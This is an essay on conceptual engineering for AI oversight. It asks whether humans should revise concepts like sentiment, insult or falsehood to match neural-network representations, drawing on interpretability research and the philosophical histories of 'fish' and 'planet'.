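# Should Humans Revise Their Concepts to Fit the Representations AI Models Use?

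## What it means to fit human concepts to a model

People who oversee AI systems describe and judge them in ordinary human terms, such as calling an answer true, a reply harmful or a plan deceptive. Oversight here means describing, checking, judging and correcting what an AI system does. The systems are neural networks, which learn from their training data how to group things, and their groupings may differ from human ones. When they do, overseers can adjust either their own concepts or the network.

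A well-studied mismatch comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a network with 4,096 internal units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then found that a single unit could separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones almost as well as all 4,096 together. A simple cut-off on that unit's value classified 92.30% of a standard set of film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative end and let the network write, it produced matching reviews, though some of the "negative" ones still contained praise. The unit became known as the "sentiment neuron".

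It is less clear whether the neuron tracks what people call sentiment. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2017 announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, that the system struggled as text moved away from reviews. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the neuron from the inputs to a sentiment classifier and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on a set of film-review sentences went from 91.76% to 91.87%. A random hundred of the other units usually predicted sentiment better than the neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, which a human reader would take as sarcasm after a scathing review. The accuracy of a classifier using the final values of all the units, not just the neuron, fell to 52.17%, roughly the rate of guessing.

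The neuron does affect the output, since overwriting it changed what the network wrote. But many other units also carry information about sentiment, and the network's internal grouping has a different boundary from the human one. Later models seem to represent sentiment more neatly. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across a range of language models, one pattern of activity "mostly captures" sentiment and causally affects the output. Because the pattern doesn't capture sentiment completely, its boundary may still differ from the human one.

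### Concepts, representations and the tools for reading them

A concept is a way of grouping things that a person or a model uses to classify, infer and act. Someone with the concept of a debt can tell debts from gifts, infer that a debt calls for repayment, and pay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, stresses that a concept is reusable, so that one can identify the same unit of information in a new context, and allows that it may have no natural description in human language. For oversight, it is enough that the grouping shows up in what the model does, even if philosophers could dispute whether a network has concepts in the full sense that people do.

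A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, one layer at a time, and the last layer produces the output. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that tracks some regularity and affects what the model does. Researchers once looked for representations in single units, but many units respond to several unrelated things, so they now look mostly for directions, which are fixed weightings across all the numbers in a layer. A feature is a direction or component that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Barez and colleagues point out that labelling a feature a "borzoi detector" can reflect a subjective human choice, and that more than one account of a mechanism can fit the same evidence.

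A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a human-labelled property from a model's internal activity. They collect examples that people have labelled (as true or false, say), record the activity *h* at one layer, and fit weights *W* and an offset *b* so that *Wh* + *b* predicts the label. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activity, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by learning patterns of its own. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from the original. Because a probe starts from a concept people already have, it cannot find a grouping that nobody thought to label.

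A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without human labels, that represents a model's activity using a few features from a large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *h* is the original activity, *z* lists how strongly each feature is active, and *D*(*z*) is the activity rebuilt from those features. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, the second encourages the network to use few features, and λ sets the balance. Human concepts enter only after training, when people, or a language model working for them, name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Even so, a dictionary can reproduce the activity accurately without reflecting how the model computes.

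Steering means changing a model's internal activity along a chosen direction to see or alter what it does. Researchers often take the difference *v* between the average activity on two contrasting sets of prompts and add a multiple of it to the activity *h* while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. Overwriting the sentiment neuron was an early, similar technique. Barez and colleagues describe a direction that can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. If steering along it works, the direction has a causal influence on refusals. But steering may also affect other things, and a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another, so success is weak evidence that the direction corresponds only to refusal.

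### Two sets that overlap

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures what humans and machines have representations of as two circles, H for humans and M for machines, that partly overlap. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports an early version of this picture from a keynote at a machine-learning conference. Kim's standard example of something only in M is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it turned the game.

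In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) compared the gap between people and machines to one between human cultures. The Korean word *jeong* means a non-romantic affection, somewhere between liking and love, that only grows with time. To understand it, a foreigner first has to learn a good deal about Korean life. Kim argued that people and machines share much less than two cultures do, and that unexpected harmful behaviour is likely to come from the representations only machines have.

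Kim's evidence that ignoring that region is harmful comes from Kim's own field. For years researchers explained image classifiers with maps highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. In 2018 Kim and colleagues scrambled the weights of a trained network, which made its predictions random, and the maps were nearly indistinguishable from those of the intact network. Kim attributes this failure to researchers pretending that M and H were the same. But the failure is stronger evidence about the maps than about the concepts, because a map that barely depends on the network's weights would mislead even if every concept in the network were a human one.

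In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even where a concept seems to lie in both circles, careful inspection will find that the human and machine versions differ. This matters more for oversight than the concepts that lie in only one circle. For example, they would label what the sentiment neuron tracks "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it is a machine concept that partly overlaps with a human one. They assume this difference rather than try to prove it in general, but the experiments on the neuron support it in that one case.

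The picture simplifies in other ways. H is not one set, as *jeong* shows, and M may not be one either. According to Barez and colleagues, there is decent evidence that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, but weaker evidence that they arrive at the same internal representations. A word fitted to one model's grouping might therefore not fit the next model's. Circles also make membership all or nothing. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) instead defines representational alignment as the *extent* to which the internal representations of two systems agree. That seems to describe the sentiment neuron better, since it agrees with people on most film reviews but differs from them elsewhere.

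### Conceptual engineering and the options for oversight

Philosophers use the term "conceptual engineering" for the work of assessing concepts and then changing, adding or dropping them, instead of only describing the ones people have. In their introduction to Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, Cappelen and Plunkett count putting a proposal into practice as part of this work, alongside assessment and design. They also note that a defective concept can hamper reasoning, hold back a theory, do moral or political damage, or be incoherent.

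Van de Poel (2025) lists several kinds of conceptual engineering: improving an existing concept, developing a new one, disposing of one (because it entrenches an injustice, for instance), and adapting or repairing one that something has disrupted. Technology often causes such disruption. *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr, 2023) argues that a new technology can open gaps in a stock of concepts, make concepts overlap, or leave them misaligned, and that the conceptual engineering done in response mostly aims to preserve a concept's existing function. Much of the trouble with AI looks like this. Nobody had complained about the concept of sentiment before 2017, and the pressure to revise it came from a model whose representation nearly matched it.

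For someone overseeing a model, there are four options when a human concept and a model's grouping come apart:

- Keep the concept. Overseers go on speaking of sentiment and treat the neuron as an imperfect gauge of it, with known errors.
- Revise the concept, giving the existing word a new boundary that follows the model. "Positive" might then take in a hostile review that ends in "Wonderful", which nobody wants. Revision has more appeal where the model's grouping captures something that people had missed.
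- Add a concept. A new word names the model's grouping and the old words stay as they are. Hewitt and colleagues favour new words, both for machine concepts and for human ones they want to convey to machines.
- Train the model to use the human concept, so that the word needs no change.

Cappelen and Plunkett list four responses to a defective concept: live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. None of these involves training the model to fit the concept. Unlike a biologist who finds that a word fits the animals badly, a developer can often change the thing that the word describes. That makes training tempting, but it has drawbacks. The developer needs to know in advance which human concepts the model should have, and the model may lose accuracy if that selection leaves out something useful.

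### Two jobs for one word

Which option is best depends on what the word is for. In oversight, people use it both to describe what happens inside a model ("this feature is active when the text is hostile") and to state what the model may not do ("do not write hostile replies"). In a 2023 talk, Kim makes a related distinction between the technical question of how to encode values in a machine and the normative question of which values those should be. Barez and colleagues say of their own field that understanding the mechanism behind refusals helps people audit and change it, but does not help them decide what the model should value.

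Suppose a shop uses a model to draft public replies to customers and forbids it to insult them. An engineer finds a feature in the model that responds to open abuse but not to a dry, cutting remark. When describing the model, the engineer should follow the feature's actual boundary, and a new word for what it responds to might prevent mistakes. But the shop would be wrong to narrow "insult" in its rule to match the feature, because customers still have just as much reason to object to the dry remark. So it may be right to add a new concept for describing the model while keeping the old one for the rule.

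In practice, however, the two jobs overlap. If the shop enforces its rule with a monitor that reads the feature, "insult" in effect comes to mean whatever triggers the monitor. This changes the standard that customers actually get, even though nobody has decided to revise the concept.

Philosophers have raised three worries that apply to both deliberate changes and this sort of drift. The first is about topic continuity, which Mamin (2025) examines in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*. A revised concept may be about something different from the old one, in which case the report "the model no longer insults people" would not answer the question people had asked. The second is the implementation problem, that nobody has enough control over meaning to put a revised concept into use, however well designed it is. The third is the loss of shared meaning, the agreement on what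 a word covers that lets people understand and trust what is said and hold one another to it. *Alignment Games* (2026) notes that people working together routinely have to repair this agreement as they go.

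## The word fish and the problem of changing the subject

English speakers once counted whales as fish. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, the whale and the sturgeon were the "royal fish", and the animal that swallowed Jonah was a great fish. Zoologists later stopped applying the word to whales, and the two uses conflicted in a New York court case in 1818, after an inspector, J. Maurice, demanded payment for inspecting casks of whale oil. Several experts argued that whales are not fish, but the jury relied on a well-established use of the word that still included whales, and sided with Maurice. Martí and Ramírez Ludeña (2020) find it plausible that the verdict was wrong and also plausible that it was right, although the two judgments contradict each other.

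The zoologists' revision of the concept "fish" is about as successful as such revisions get. If it is still unclear whether the experts and the jury were talking about the same thing, the same doubt will apply to anyone who revises a word to fit a model.

### Explication

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the example of fish to explain explication, his term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. He took the everyday concept of a fish to be roughly an animal living in water. Zoologists had replaced it with a much narrower concept, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills throughout its life, but had kept the word "fish". To avoid confusing the two, Carnap called the zoologists' concept "piscis", the Latin for fish. Because the zoologists kept the old word, they revised an existing concept. If they had used a new word, as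 Carnap did, they would have added a concept instead.

Carnap thought zoologists' discoveries about whales gave them a reason to change the rules for using the word "fish", rather than revealing a factual error in the old statement that whales are fish.

An explication begins by clarifying which uses of the old concept matter and for what purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the example of the logician Alfred Tarski, who explicated "true" as it applies to sentences and left "true friend" alone. The new concept should then meet four requirements, each of which is a matter of degree:

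- Similarity. The new concept should preserve the uses picked out at the start, though it need not cover exactly the same things. Piscis covers cod, herring and sturgeon, as "fish" always did. It leaves out whales, which had been clear cases of fish. Carnap accepted this, writing that "considerable differences are permitted".
- Exactness. The new concept should have explicit rules of use. "Lives in water" leaves it unclear what to say about an otter or a frog. Two zoologists can check whether an animal has a backbone and keeps its gills for life.
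- Fruitfulness. The new concept should support general statements, ideally laws. Someone who learns that an animal is a piscis can infer a good deal about its blood, breathing and skeleton. Someone who learns only that it lives in water can infer much less, since a whale's anatomy is closer to a cow's than to a cod's.
- Simplicity. Among concepts that do equally well on the other requirements, the simplest is best. "Animal living in water" was simpler than piscis, and zoologists dropped it anyway, because simplicity comes last.

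These requirements can conflict. Keeping whales in the concept would have made it more similar to the old one but less fruitful. Carnap gave no formula for weighing the requirements against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no explication of a concept is "correct" on this approach, only better or worse for a purpose, and several can coexist. A zoologist may need piscis, while an inspector of oil casks has good reason to want a concept that includes whales. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what happens when both use the same word in the same courtroom.

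An explication can also be replaced. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so biologists who classify animals strictly by descent now reject a group that contains every fish but no land vertebrates as a natural group.

### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve the typical philosophical problem, and that the person offering it has merely changed the subject. Strawson did not deny that exact concepts are useful in science. His complaint was about using them to answer questions that people ask in everyday terms. Applied to whales, the argument goes as follows:

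1. A merchant asks whether whales are fish, and means by "fish" roughly an animal that lives in water.
2. An expert replaces this concept with piscis, which has a different extension (the set of things that a word covers).
3. The expert answers that whales are not fish, meaning that they are not pisces.
4. That answer is true. But the answer to the merchant's question is yes, because whales do live in water.
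5. So the expert has not answered the merchant's question, and since both of them say "fish", they may not notice.

Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because everyday language is vague and ambiguous. Such a problem may disappear once someone states it precisely, and then no question worth answering has been lost. He also denied that a sharp line separates everyday language from the constructed languages of science, which became precise only gradually.

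Carnap's own work on evidence is a good example of a problem that disappears. When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they may mean that *H* is likely given the evidence (P(*H* | *E*) is above some threshold) or that the evidence raises the probability of *H* (P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*)). The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some apparently obvious principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap pointed out that some of those principles are about the threshold and others about the increase, so anyone who combines them is mixing two concepts.

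The merchant has made no such mistake. "Do whales live in water?" is a clear question with a clear answer, and replacing it with a question about gills doesn't expose any confusion in it. So Carnap's reply meets Strawson's objection only when the original question is muddled. Many questions people ask about AI systems are clear enough, such as whether a chatbot gave a customer a false delivery date.

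### Topics coarser than meanings

Other replies deny that changing a word's extension changes the subject. In *Fixing Language* (2018), the philosopher Herman Cappelen argues that a word's meaning can change somewhat while people go on using it to talk about the same topic, because topics are coarser than meanings. Cappelen uses "meaning" mainly for a word's intension, the rule that determines what the word covers in any possible situation.

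The evidence comes from how people report speech. Suppose one critic calls a theory interesting compared with all theories, and another calls it interesting compared with this year's. "Interesting" applies to a different set of theories for each critic, yet a listener can truthfully report that both said the theory is interesting. If people can say the same thing with slightly different meanings, perhaps a seventeenth-century sailor and a modern zoologist can both be talking about fish.

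Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, observe that Cappelen has no account of what topics are. On his view, a revision preserves the topic as long as it stays within certain "limits of revision", but his theory does not determine where those limits lie. He treats sameness of topic as basic and does not try to define it. Dropping whales from "fish" seems to be within the limits, while dropping everything except cod seems to be outside them. For a case in between, someone proposing a revision has only their intuition about whether the topic is the same, which the theory was supposed to explain.

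Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, makes two further criticisms. First, showing that a topic can survive a change of extension doesn't explain how it survives. Second, the evidence from speech reports covers only small changes. If one person calls a five-year-old tall and another calls a basketball player tall, their standards may not overlap at all, and listeners will say that they are discussing different things. But Sawyer thinks that some revised terms keep their topic even though nothing could satisfy both the old and new definitions. The definition of "atom" once required atoms to be indivisible and now requires them to be divisible, yet physicists seem to have gone on talking about atoms.

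Another problem with relying on reports is that they reuse the disputed word. "The jury and the experts disagreed about whether whales are fish" sounds fine whether they used "fish" for the same thing or for two different things, so we can't tell from the report which they did.

### Concepts that hold a topic in place

Sawyer proposes that a word is connected to the world in two ways. It has a meaning, which depends on how the community uses the word and whom people defer to, and which determines the word's extension. It also expresses a concept, which depends on a relation to some objective property and fixes the topic. Usage can therefore change while the concept keeps the topic the same.

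The argument for having both comes from an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge. Someone fully understands what the community means by "sofa" but suspects that the whole community is wrong about what sofas are. This doubt makes sense, and it is about sofas rather than English, so something other than communal usage must make it about sofas.

Koch and colleagues illustrate the proposal with fish. "Fish" may have covered whales in the seventeenth century and doesn't now, but the topic has stayed the same. People can therefore describe the exclusion of whales as a scientific discovery, which is presumably how the experts in 1818 saw it. Carnap thought it was a change in the rules of language. If Sawyer is right, the merchant was mistaken about fish all along, and step 4 of Strawson's argument fails.

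The proposal does not explain which property the old concept was connected to. Living in water is an objective property too, and seventeenth-century sailors dealt with whales as well as cod. There may have been no natural group for the concept to pick out. The same difficulty affects "whale". The MIT Press Reader notes that dolphins are more closely related to the other toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales, and concludes that the everyday category of whales is biologically arbitrary. Dolphins are excluded because they aren't big enough. People still manage to talk about whales, so if a property fixes what they are talking about, we cannot identify it from biology.

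Sawyer later argues, in *Kinds of Kinds*, that people can change what makes something a member of a social kind, such as crime or marriage, but not what makes an atom hydrogen or a statement true. Begging made someone a criminal in Scotland until 1982, so "criminal" then came to cover fewer people while the topic stayed the same. When people seem to revise a concept of a natural kind like hydrogen or a philosophical kind like truth, Sawyer argues, they have either understood better what their word already referred to or replaced it with a new word that sounds the same.

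This explains the 1818 trial fairly well. In zoology, "fish" would be a candidate for a natural kind, and the experts could report what they had found out about it. In a rule about inspecting oil, it was closer to a social kind, and lawmakers could decide whether it included whales. Both verdicts would then seem plausible because the court was using one word for two kinds.

### Same function, new boundary

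Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, agrees with Sawyer that a topic can stay the same when the extension changes, but explains it differently. People often improve a concept by learning more about what it covers. Sometimes they change what it covers instead. Haslanger argues that they can do this without replacing the concept, because a concept's content is not essential to it.

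The simplest example is the metre, whose length scientists have fixed in at least six ways since 1798 as they looked for a more stable and precise standard. Some of these changes altered very slightly which things are a metre long, but it would be odd to conclude that there have been several concepts of a metre. Unlike "fish", however, the metre was stipulated for a known purpose, which makes it an easy case, as Haslanger acknowledges.

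For words like that, Haslanger looks at how a concept relates to other concepts. "Water" and "H2O" cover the same stuff, but people use "water" to choose among drinks and "H2O" to classify chemicals. If drinkable water became scarce enough, people might start using "water" only for what is fit to drink. It could still be the same concept, since it would keep its place among drinks.

On one view, a revised concept has to keep its function. The abstract of *How Not to Not Change the Subject* attributes to Haslanger the claim that function, not content, is essential to a concept. Haslanger's main illustration is marriage. In societies that limited it to a man and a woman, marriage regulated sexual intimacy, provided for the care of children and created economic units. Same-sex couples could do all of this, so widening "marriage" to include them gave more couples the same place in the social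 system.

Cappelen objects that words don't have functions of the required kind. In his view, "salmon" is useful for talking about salmon, and beyond that people can do anything they like with it. The philosopher Amie Thomasson answers that not every use is a function. Using a screwdriver to open a tin of paint doesn't make it a tin opener. Haslanger instead describes functions as relative to a system. For example, bees are pollinators relative to growing corn and producers relative to making honey. The person asking chooses which system to consider.

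That last step weakens the reply to Strawson. Piscis serves the same purpose in zoology as "fish" did, sorting animals into kinds, and does it better, but excluding whales breaks a category that was working well for whaling and the oil trade. So whether the experts changed the subject depends on which system we choose, and the experts and the merchant would choose different ones.

Preserving function is also difficult because reformers often want to get rid of some of it. Haslanger argues that marriage helped to keep women in the United States in low-skilled jobs between 1870 and 1922, and would like such effects to end. So only some functions can count towards the concept's identity. Haslanger deliberately gives no rule for deciding which ones count, or when to revise a word rather than introduce a new one, and calls this a matter of judgment. That may be the honest position, but it means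 that two people who both accept the view can disagree about any particular revision and have nothing further to appeal to.

### A model's "falsehood"

Suppose that a researcher finds a feature in a language model that is active on lies, sarcasm and fiction, and inactive on honest mistakes. An overseer proposes to call whatever activates the feature "falsehood", and to tell customers how many falsehoods the model produces. Leave aside whether anyone has enough control over meaning to make this stick. The new boundary would differ from the ordinary one in both directions:

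| Text | A falsehood in the ordinary sense? | Is the feature active? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Your parcel left yesterday", from a seller who knows that it didn't | Yes | Yes |
| "Lovely weather", said in a storm | Not normally | Yes |
| "The dragon landed on the roof", in a story | Not normally | Yes |
| A wrong delivery date, given in good faith | Yes | No |

Strawson's objection applies directly, because a customer who asks how often the model says something false will get a number that includes statements about dragons and leaves out wrong delivery dates.

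Carnap's method permits the change for some purposes. The new concept is exact, because a cut-off on the feature's activity decides every case. It could also be fruitful. If steering along the feature changed the model's lies, jokes and stories together, engineers could state generalisations about the model that they couldn't state with the ordinary concept. Poor similarity to the ordinary concept might be acceptable for that work. It isn't acceptable when the purpose is to tell customers what to believe, since the honest mistakes are among the things they most need to know about.

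On Cappelen's view, the proposal probably goes too far, but the view does little to explain why. If a customer complains of a falsehood about a delivery date and the overseer records a falsehood about a dragon, few people would say they had made the same complaint, which suggests that the topic has changed. But lies belong to both groupings, so the groupings overlap somewhat, and without a theory of topics nobody can say how much overlap is needed to preserve the topic.

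Sawyer's account rules out the change most firmly. For Sawyer, a revision has to be a better account of the same subject, and the model's grouping is a worse account of falsehood, because a wrong delivery date is false whether or not a feature responds to it. Sawyer would not object to the size of the shift, since a topic can survive a complete change of extension. Sawyer also counts truth among the philosophical kinds, and falsehood presumably belongs with it. Nobody can change what makes a statement false, so the overseer would only have introduced a new word that sounds like "falsehood".

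If function is what matters, the answer depends on what the word is used for. People use "falsehood" to warn others not to take a statement at face value. The new grouping serves this purpose tolerably well for sarcasm and stories, but fails for honest mistakes. People also use the word to complain that someone has been misinformed, and the new grouping is useless for this because a novelist hasn't misinformed anybody. Keeping the old word would also keep its associations. Haslanger points out that the associations of "marriage" helped same-sex couples win legal recognition, which a new term such as "life partnership" would probably have delayed. But the associations of "falsehood" would make a model that writes stories look dishonest.

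The overseer could give the group its own name, as Carnap did with "piscis", without contradicting any of these accounts. The customer's question would then keep its old meaning, and someone would still have to count the wrong delivery dates.

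## The word planet and the problem of putting a new meaning into use

The implementation problem is that perhaps nobody can get people to adopt a proposed revision to a concept. The word "planet" is a good test. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the astronomers' professional body, redefined it by a vote in 2006. The IAU already named objects in the sky, so it had about as much authority over an ordinary word as any group of experts is likely to get.

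### Why astronomers voted

From the 1990s, better telescopes revealed many icy bodies beyond Neptune, and the IAU named them by the procedure it used for asteroids and comets. In 2005 astronomers found Eris, which has about a third more mass than Pluto (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*). If Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too. The naming procedure for small bodies didn't apply to planets, so nobody could name Eris until someone decided whether it was a planet. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues argue in *Moons Are Planets* (2021) that the IAU should simply have changed its naming procedure. They openly oppose the 2006 definition, and one of them, Alan Stern, led NASA's mission to Pluto, but they document the events in detail.

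After a working group failed to agree on a definition, the IAU's leaders appointed a new committee in early 2006 that included historians and writers. They told it to keep its discussions secret, although IAU rules required scientific motions to circulate months in advance. The committee released its draft only after the general assembly in Prague had begun. The draft defined a planet as a body that orbits a star and is round because of its own gravity, which would have added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon. Astronomers who study orbits were angry that the draft ignored whether a body dominates its surroundings. In about four days they wrote a rival definition and took it to a vote.

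Their version won on 24 August 2006. It says that a planet:

- orbits the Sun;
- has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape;
- "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit", which means roughly that it has swept up, thrown out or taken control of the smaller bodies nearby.

A footnote lists the eight planets. A body that meets the first two conditions but not the third, and isn't a moon, is a "dwarf planet". Despite the name, the IAU treats dwarf planets as a separate class and not as small planets. Pluto, Ceres and Eris were the first dwarf planets.

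More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the assembly, but only a little over 400, out of a membership of roughly 9,000, were still there to vote. Nobody counted the votes on the definition. The IAU (2006) announced "a great majority", while the committee's chair, Owen Gingerich, who watched by video, recalled a margin of about six votes. The IAU's published count of 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions, was for a separate resolution that made Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects. Members also rejected an amendment, with only 91 in favour, that would have called the other eight "classical planets" and left room for Pluto to be another kind of planet. They chose to narrow the old word instead of coining a new one for the eight.

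### Twenty years of use

Science textbooks now teach the IAU's definition, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge, but some planetary scientists still call moons planets. Metzger and colleagues found 149 examples of researchers doing this, starting in the 1960s and continuing after the IAU's vote, mostly in descriptions of a moon's atmosphere, interior or ocean. A 2010 book on Jupiter's moon Europa calls it a planet throughout, though it notes that Europa is formally a moon. Other researchers write "world", apparently because they think they are no longer allowed to write "planet". Metzger and colleagues gathered their examples by hand and did not count the papers that call a moon a moon, so we don't know how common the usage is.

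These scientists have a practical reason for their usage. Someone comparing the weather on Mars and on Saturn's moon Titan needs a word for both, and what each body orbits matters little to the comparison. Before 2006 the two usages seem to have coexisted without much trouble. Metzger and colleagues cite the anthropologist Lisa Messeri's argument that the vagueness of "planet" had let different groups of researchers discuss their work without agreeing on a definition, until the vote disrupted this.

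Both sides of the dispute over Pluto compare themselves to the zoologists who stopped calling whales fish. Metzger and colleagues think the IAU adopted a folk category that scientists should have resisted, as zoologists did with whales. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, makes the same comparison to defend excluding Pluto.

The argument over Pluto has come back outside science. In April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he was "very much in the camp of 'Make Pluto a Planet Again'". The German broadcaster n-tv's report *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) attributes this mainly to national honour, since Pluto was the only planet that an American had discovered. The astronomer Mike Brown, who discovered Eris, thinks any reversal would owe more to nostalgia than to science (Brown,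 in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*). Some scientists also want Pluto back. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne told Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, that Pluto, Eris, Ceres and the other dwarf planets are all planets.

There has also been an attempt to repair the definition. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, object that it is vague and that it excludes every planet outside the Solar System, because it requires a planet to orbit the Sun. According to UBC Magazine's *What exactly is a planet?*, they would instead require a planet to orbit one or more stars, brown dwarfs or stellar remnants, and to have a mass between 10²³ kg and 13 times that of Jupiter. Pluto's mass is about 1.3 × 10²² kg, so it would still miss out. The three approaches classify some familiar bodies as follows:

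| Body | IAU definition (2006) | Proposal by Margot and colleagues | Usage that Metzger and colleagues defend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | Planet | Planet | Planet |
| Pluto | Not a planet | Not a planet | Planet |
| Earth's Moon | Not a planet | Not a planet | Planet |
| A body like Jupiter orbiting another star | Not a planet | Planet | Planet |

The proposal never reached a vote. The president of the IAU's planetary division wanted members to discuss it and reach a consensus first, according to a February 2024 message included in UCLA SETI's *IAU Response to Proposed Planet Definition Resolution*. The 2006 definition did not have to meet that standard. Margot told reporters that the group would probably resubmit the proposal before the 2027 general assembly, according to ScienceAlert.

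The meaning of "planet" had changed before without a vote. Astronomers called asteroids planets for about 150 years. In the early 1950s, Gerard Kuiper published papers on how asteroids had formed, which gave other researchers a reason to classify most of them separately from planets. Within about ten years, the old usage had nearly disappeared. *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets* (2018) identifies Kuiper's 1953 paper as the turning point.

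Moons dropped out of the category much more slowly. Astronomers used to call them "secondary planets", and textbooks taught until the 1920s that they were planets. Metzger and colleagues measured how often publications about planets used the term "secondary planet". Its decline closely followed one side of a bell curve, *n*(*y*) = *n*₀ exp(−(*y* − *y*₀)² / 2σ²), where *y* is the year, *y*₀ is about 1714 and σ is about 69 years. Metzger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the change spread by diffusion, as one writer after another chose the shorter word "satellite". They found nobody in the literature of the time arguing that moons were not planets.

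### Who controls a meaning

Cappelen is pessimistic about changing meanings on purpose because he thinks that what a word covers depends partly on facts outside any speaker's head. As Koch and colleagues report, these include what the experts in a community think, how people have used the word since its introduction, and what the world is like. Cappelen argues that these facts are too complex and unstable for anyone to grasp, and that we can't control them anyway. A reformer is therefore very unlikely to succeed, and a change that does come about may have little to do with the reformer's plan.

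The history of "planet" supports much of this. The IAU could not change how people had used the word in the past, and it could not speak for all the experts, since many planetary geologists were not members. Its leaders couldn't control their own meeting, where a rival text replaced the committee's draft within days. The slow disappearance of "secondary planet" is also the kind of change Cappelen has in mind, in which a word's coverage shifts without anyone deciding that it should. But the textbooks are harder for him to explain, because a group of people decided that schools should teach eight planets, and now schools do. Cappelen could answer that what people say has changed but the meaning of "planet" may not have. On his view it is hard to know whether the meaning has changed, because we would need to grasp facts that he thinks we can't.

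One group of replies disputes the theory of meaning. Steffen Koch points to theories by the philosophers Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt that were meant to explain how words change what they refer to. On Evans's theory, roughly, a word refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. If enough speakers use a word as though it had a new meaning, they are misusing it at first, but eventually the main source changes and the meaning changes with it. Koch calls this "collective long-range control". Asteroids fit this account well, since astronomers stopped calling them planets and after a while it was false that they were planets. Pluto fits less well. A group can control something that no member can control alone, but only if most of the group cooperates, and the IAU never had the cooperation of the planetary geologists. Koch's reply shows that deliberate change is possible,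 but it leaves a would-be reformer with little power to produce it.

Mark Pinder argues that a reformer often doesn't need a theory of meaning. A football pundit might announce that a "statistician" is a fan who never plays but knows all the numbers, and then argue that statisticians make poor referees. If the audience follows the argument, the new definition has worked, whatever the word means in English, because only what the speaker intends to convey by it has changed. The IAU described its resolution as a definition for "IAU usage", and by that standard it succeeded at once, because the IAU could classify Eris and then name it. Pinder thinks that most of the projects philosophers discuss are local in this way. But that seems too modest a description of the debate in Prague, where both sides argued about what the public would accept.

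According to Jennifer Nado and Jared Riggs, reformers care about how people use a word, not its official meaning. Nado imagines that a god of semantics reveals that "marriage" has always referred only to a man and a woman, and that new usage cannot change this. Reformers would still try to persuade people to classify same-sex couples with other married couples. Riggs imagines a philosopher who wants people to call a belief "justified" when they can defend it to their peers. If everyone does so and their theories improve as a result, the philosopher has no reason to mind if the word's meaning, strictly speaking, hasn't changed. Nado concludes that reformers should aim to change a classification procedure, which is a method for deciding what belongs in a category.

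This seems right about astronomy. If it turned out that "planet" had covered Pluto all along, textbooks could still list eight planets and the IAU would have lost very little. The view is less convincing when the word appears in a rule. The jury in the whale-oil case could not reach a verdict by asking how zoologists would like people to sort animals. A company that promises its customers no "deceptive" replies may end up in the same position.

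Edouard Machery would also leave meaning aside, but he wants to change how people think more directly. He thinks conceptual engineers want people to reason better, for example by avoiding contradictions and making reliable inferences, and that Cappelen takes an unnecessary "semantic detour" to get there. For Machery, a concept is the information that comes to mind automatically when someone thinks about a category, so his test of whether a concept has been revised is more demanding than the others. Someone who learned at school that there were nine planets might answer a quiz question correctly and still picture Pluto at the end of the row. On Nado's account, that person could be deliberately following the new procedure, but their concept, in Machery's sense, would be at best half revised.

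### Why old habits of classification return

If reformers need to change how people classify things rather than what words mean, they still need to know whether they can. Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, calls this the feasibility question and separates it from the implementation problem, because the answer depends more on psychology and social conditions than on theories of meaning.

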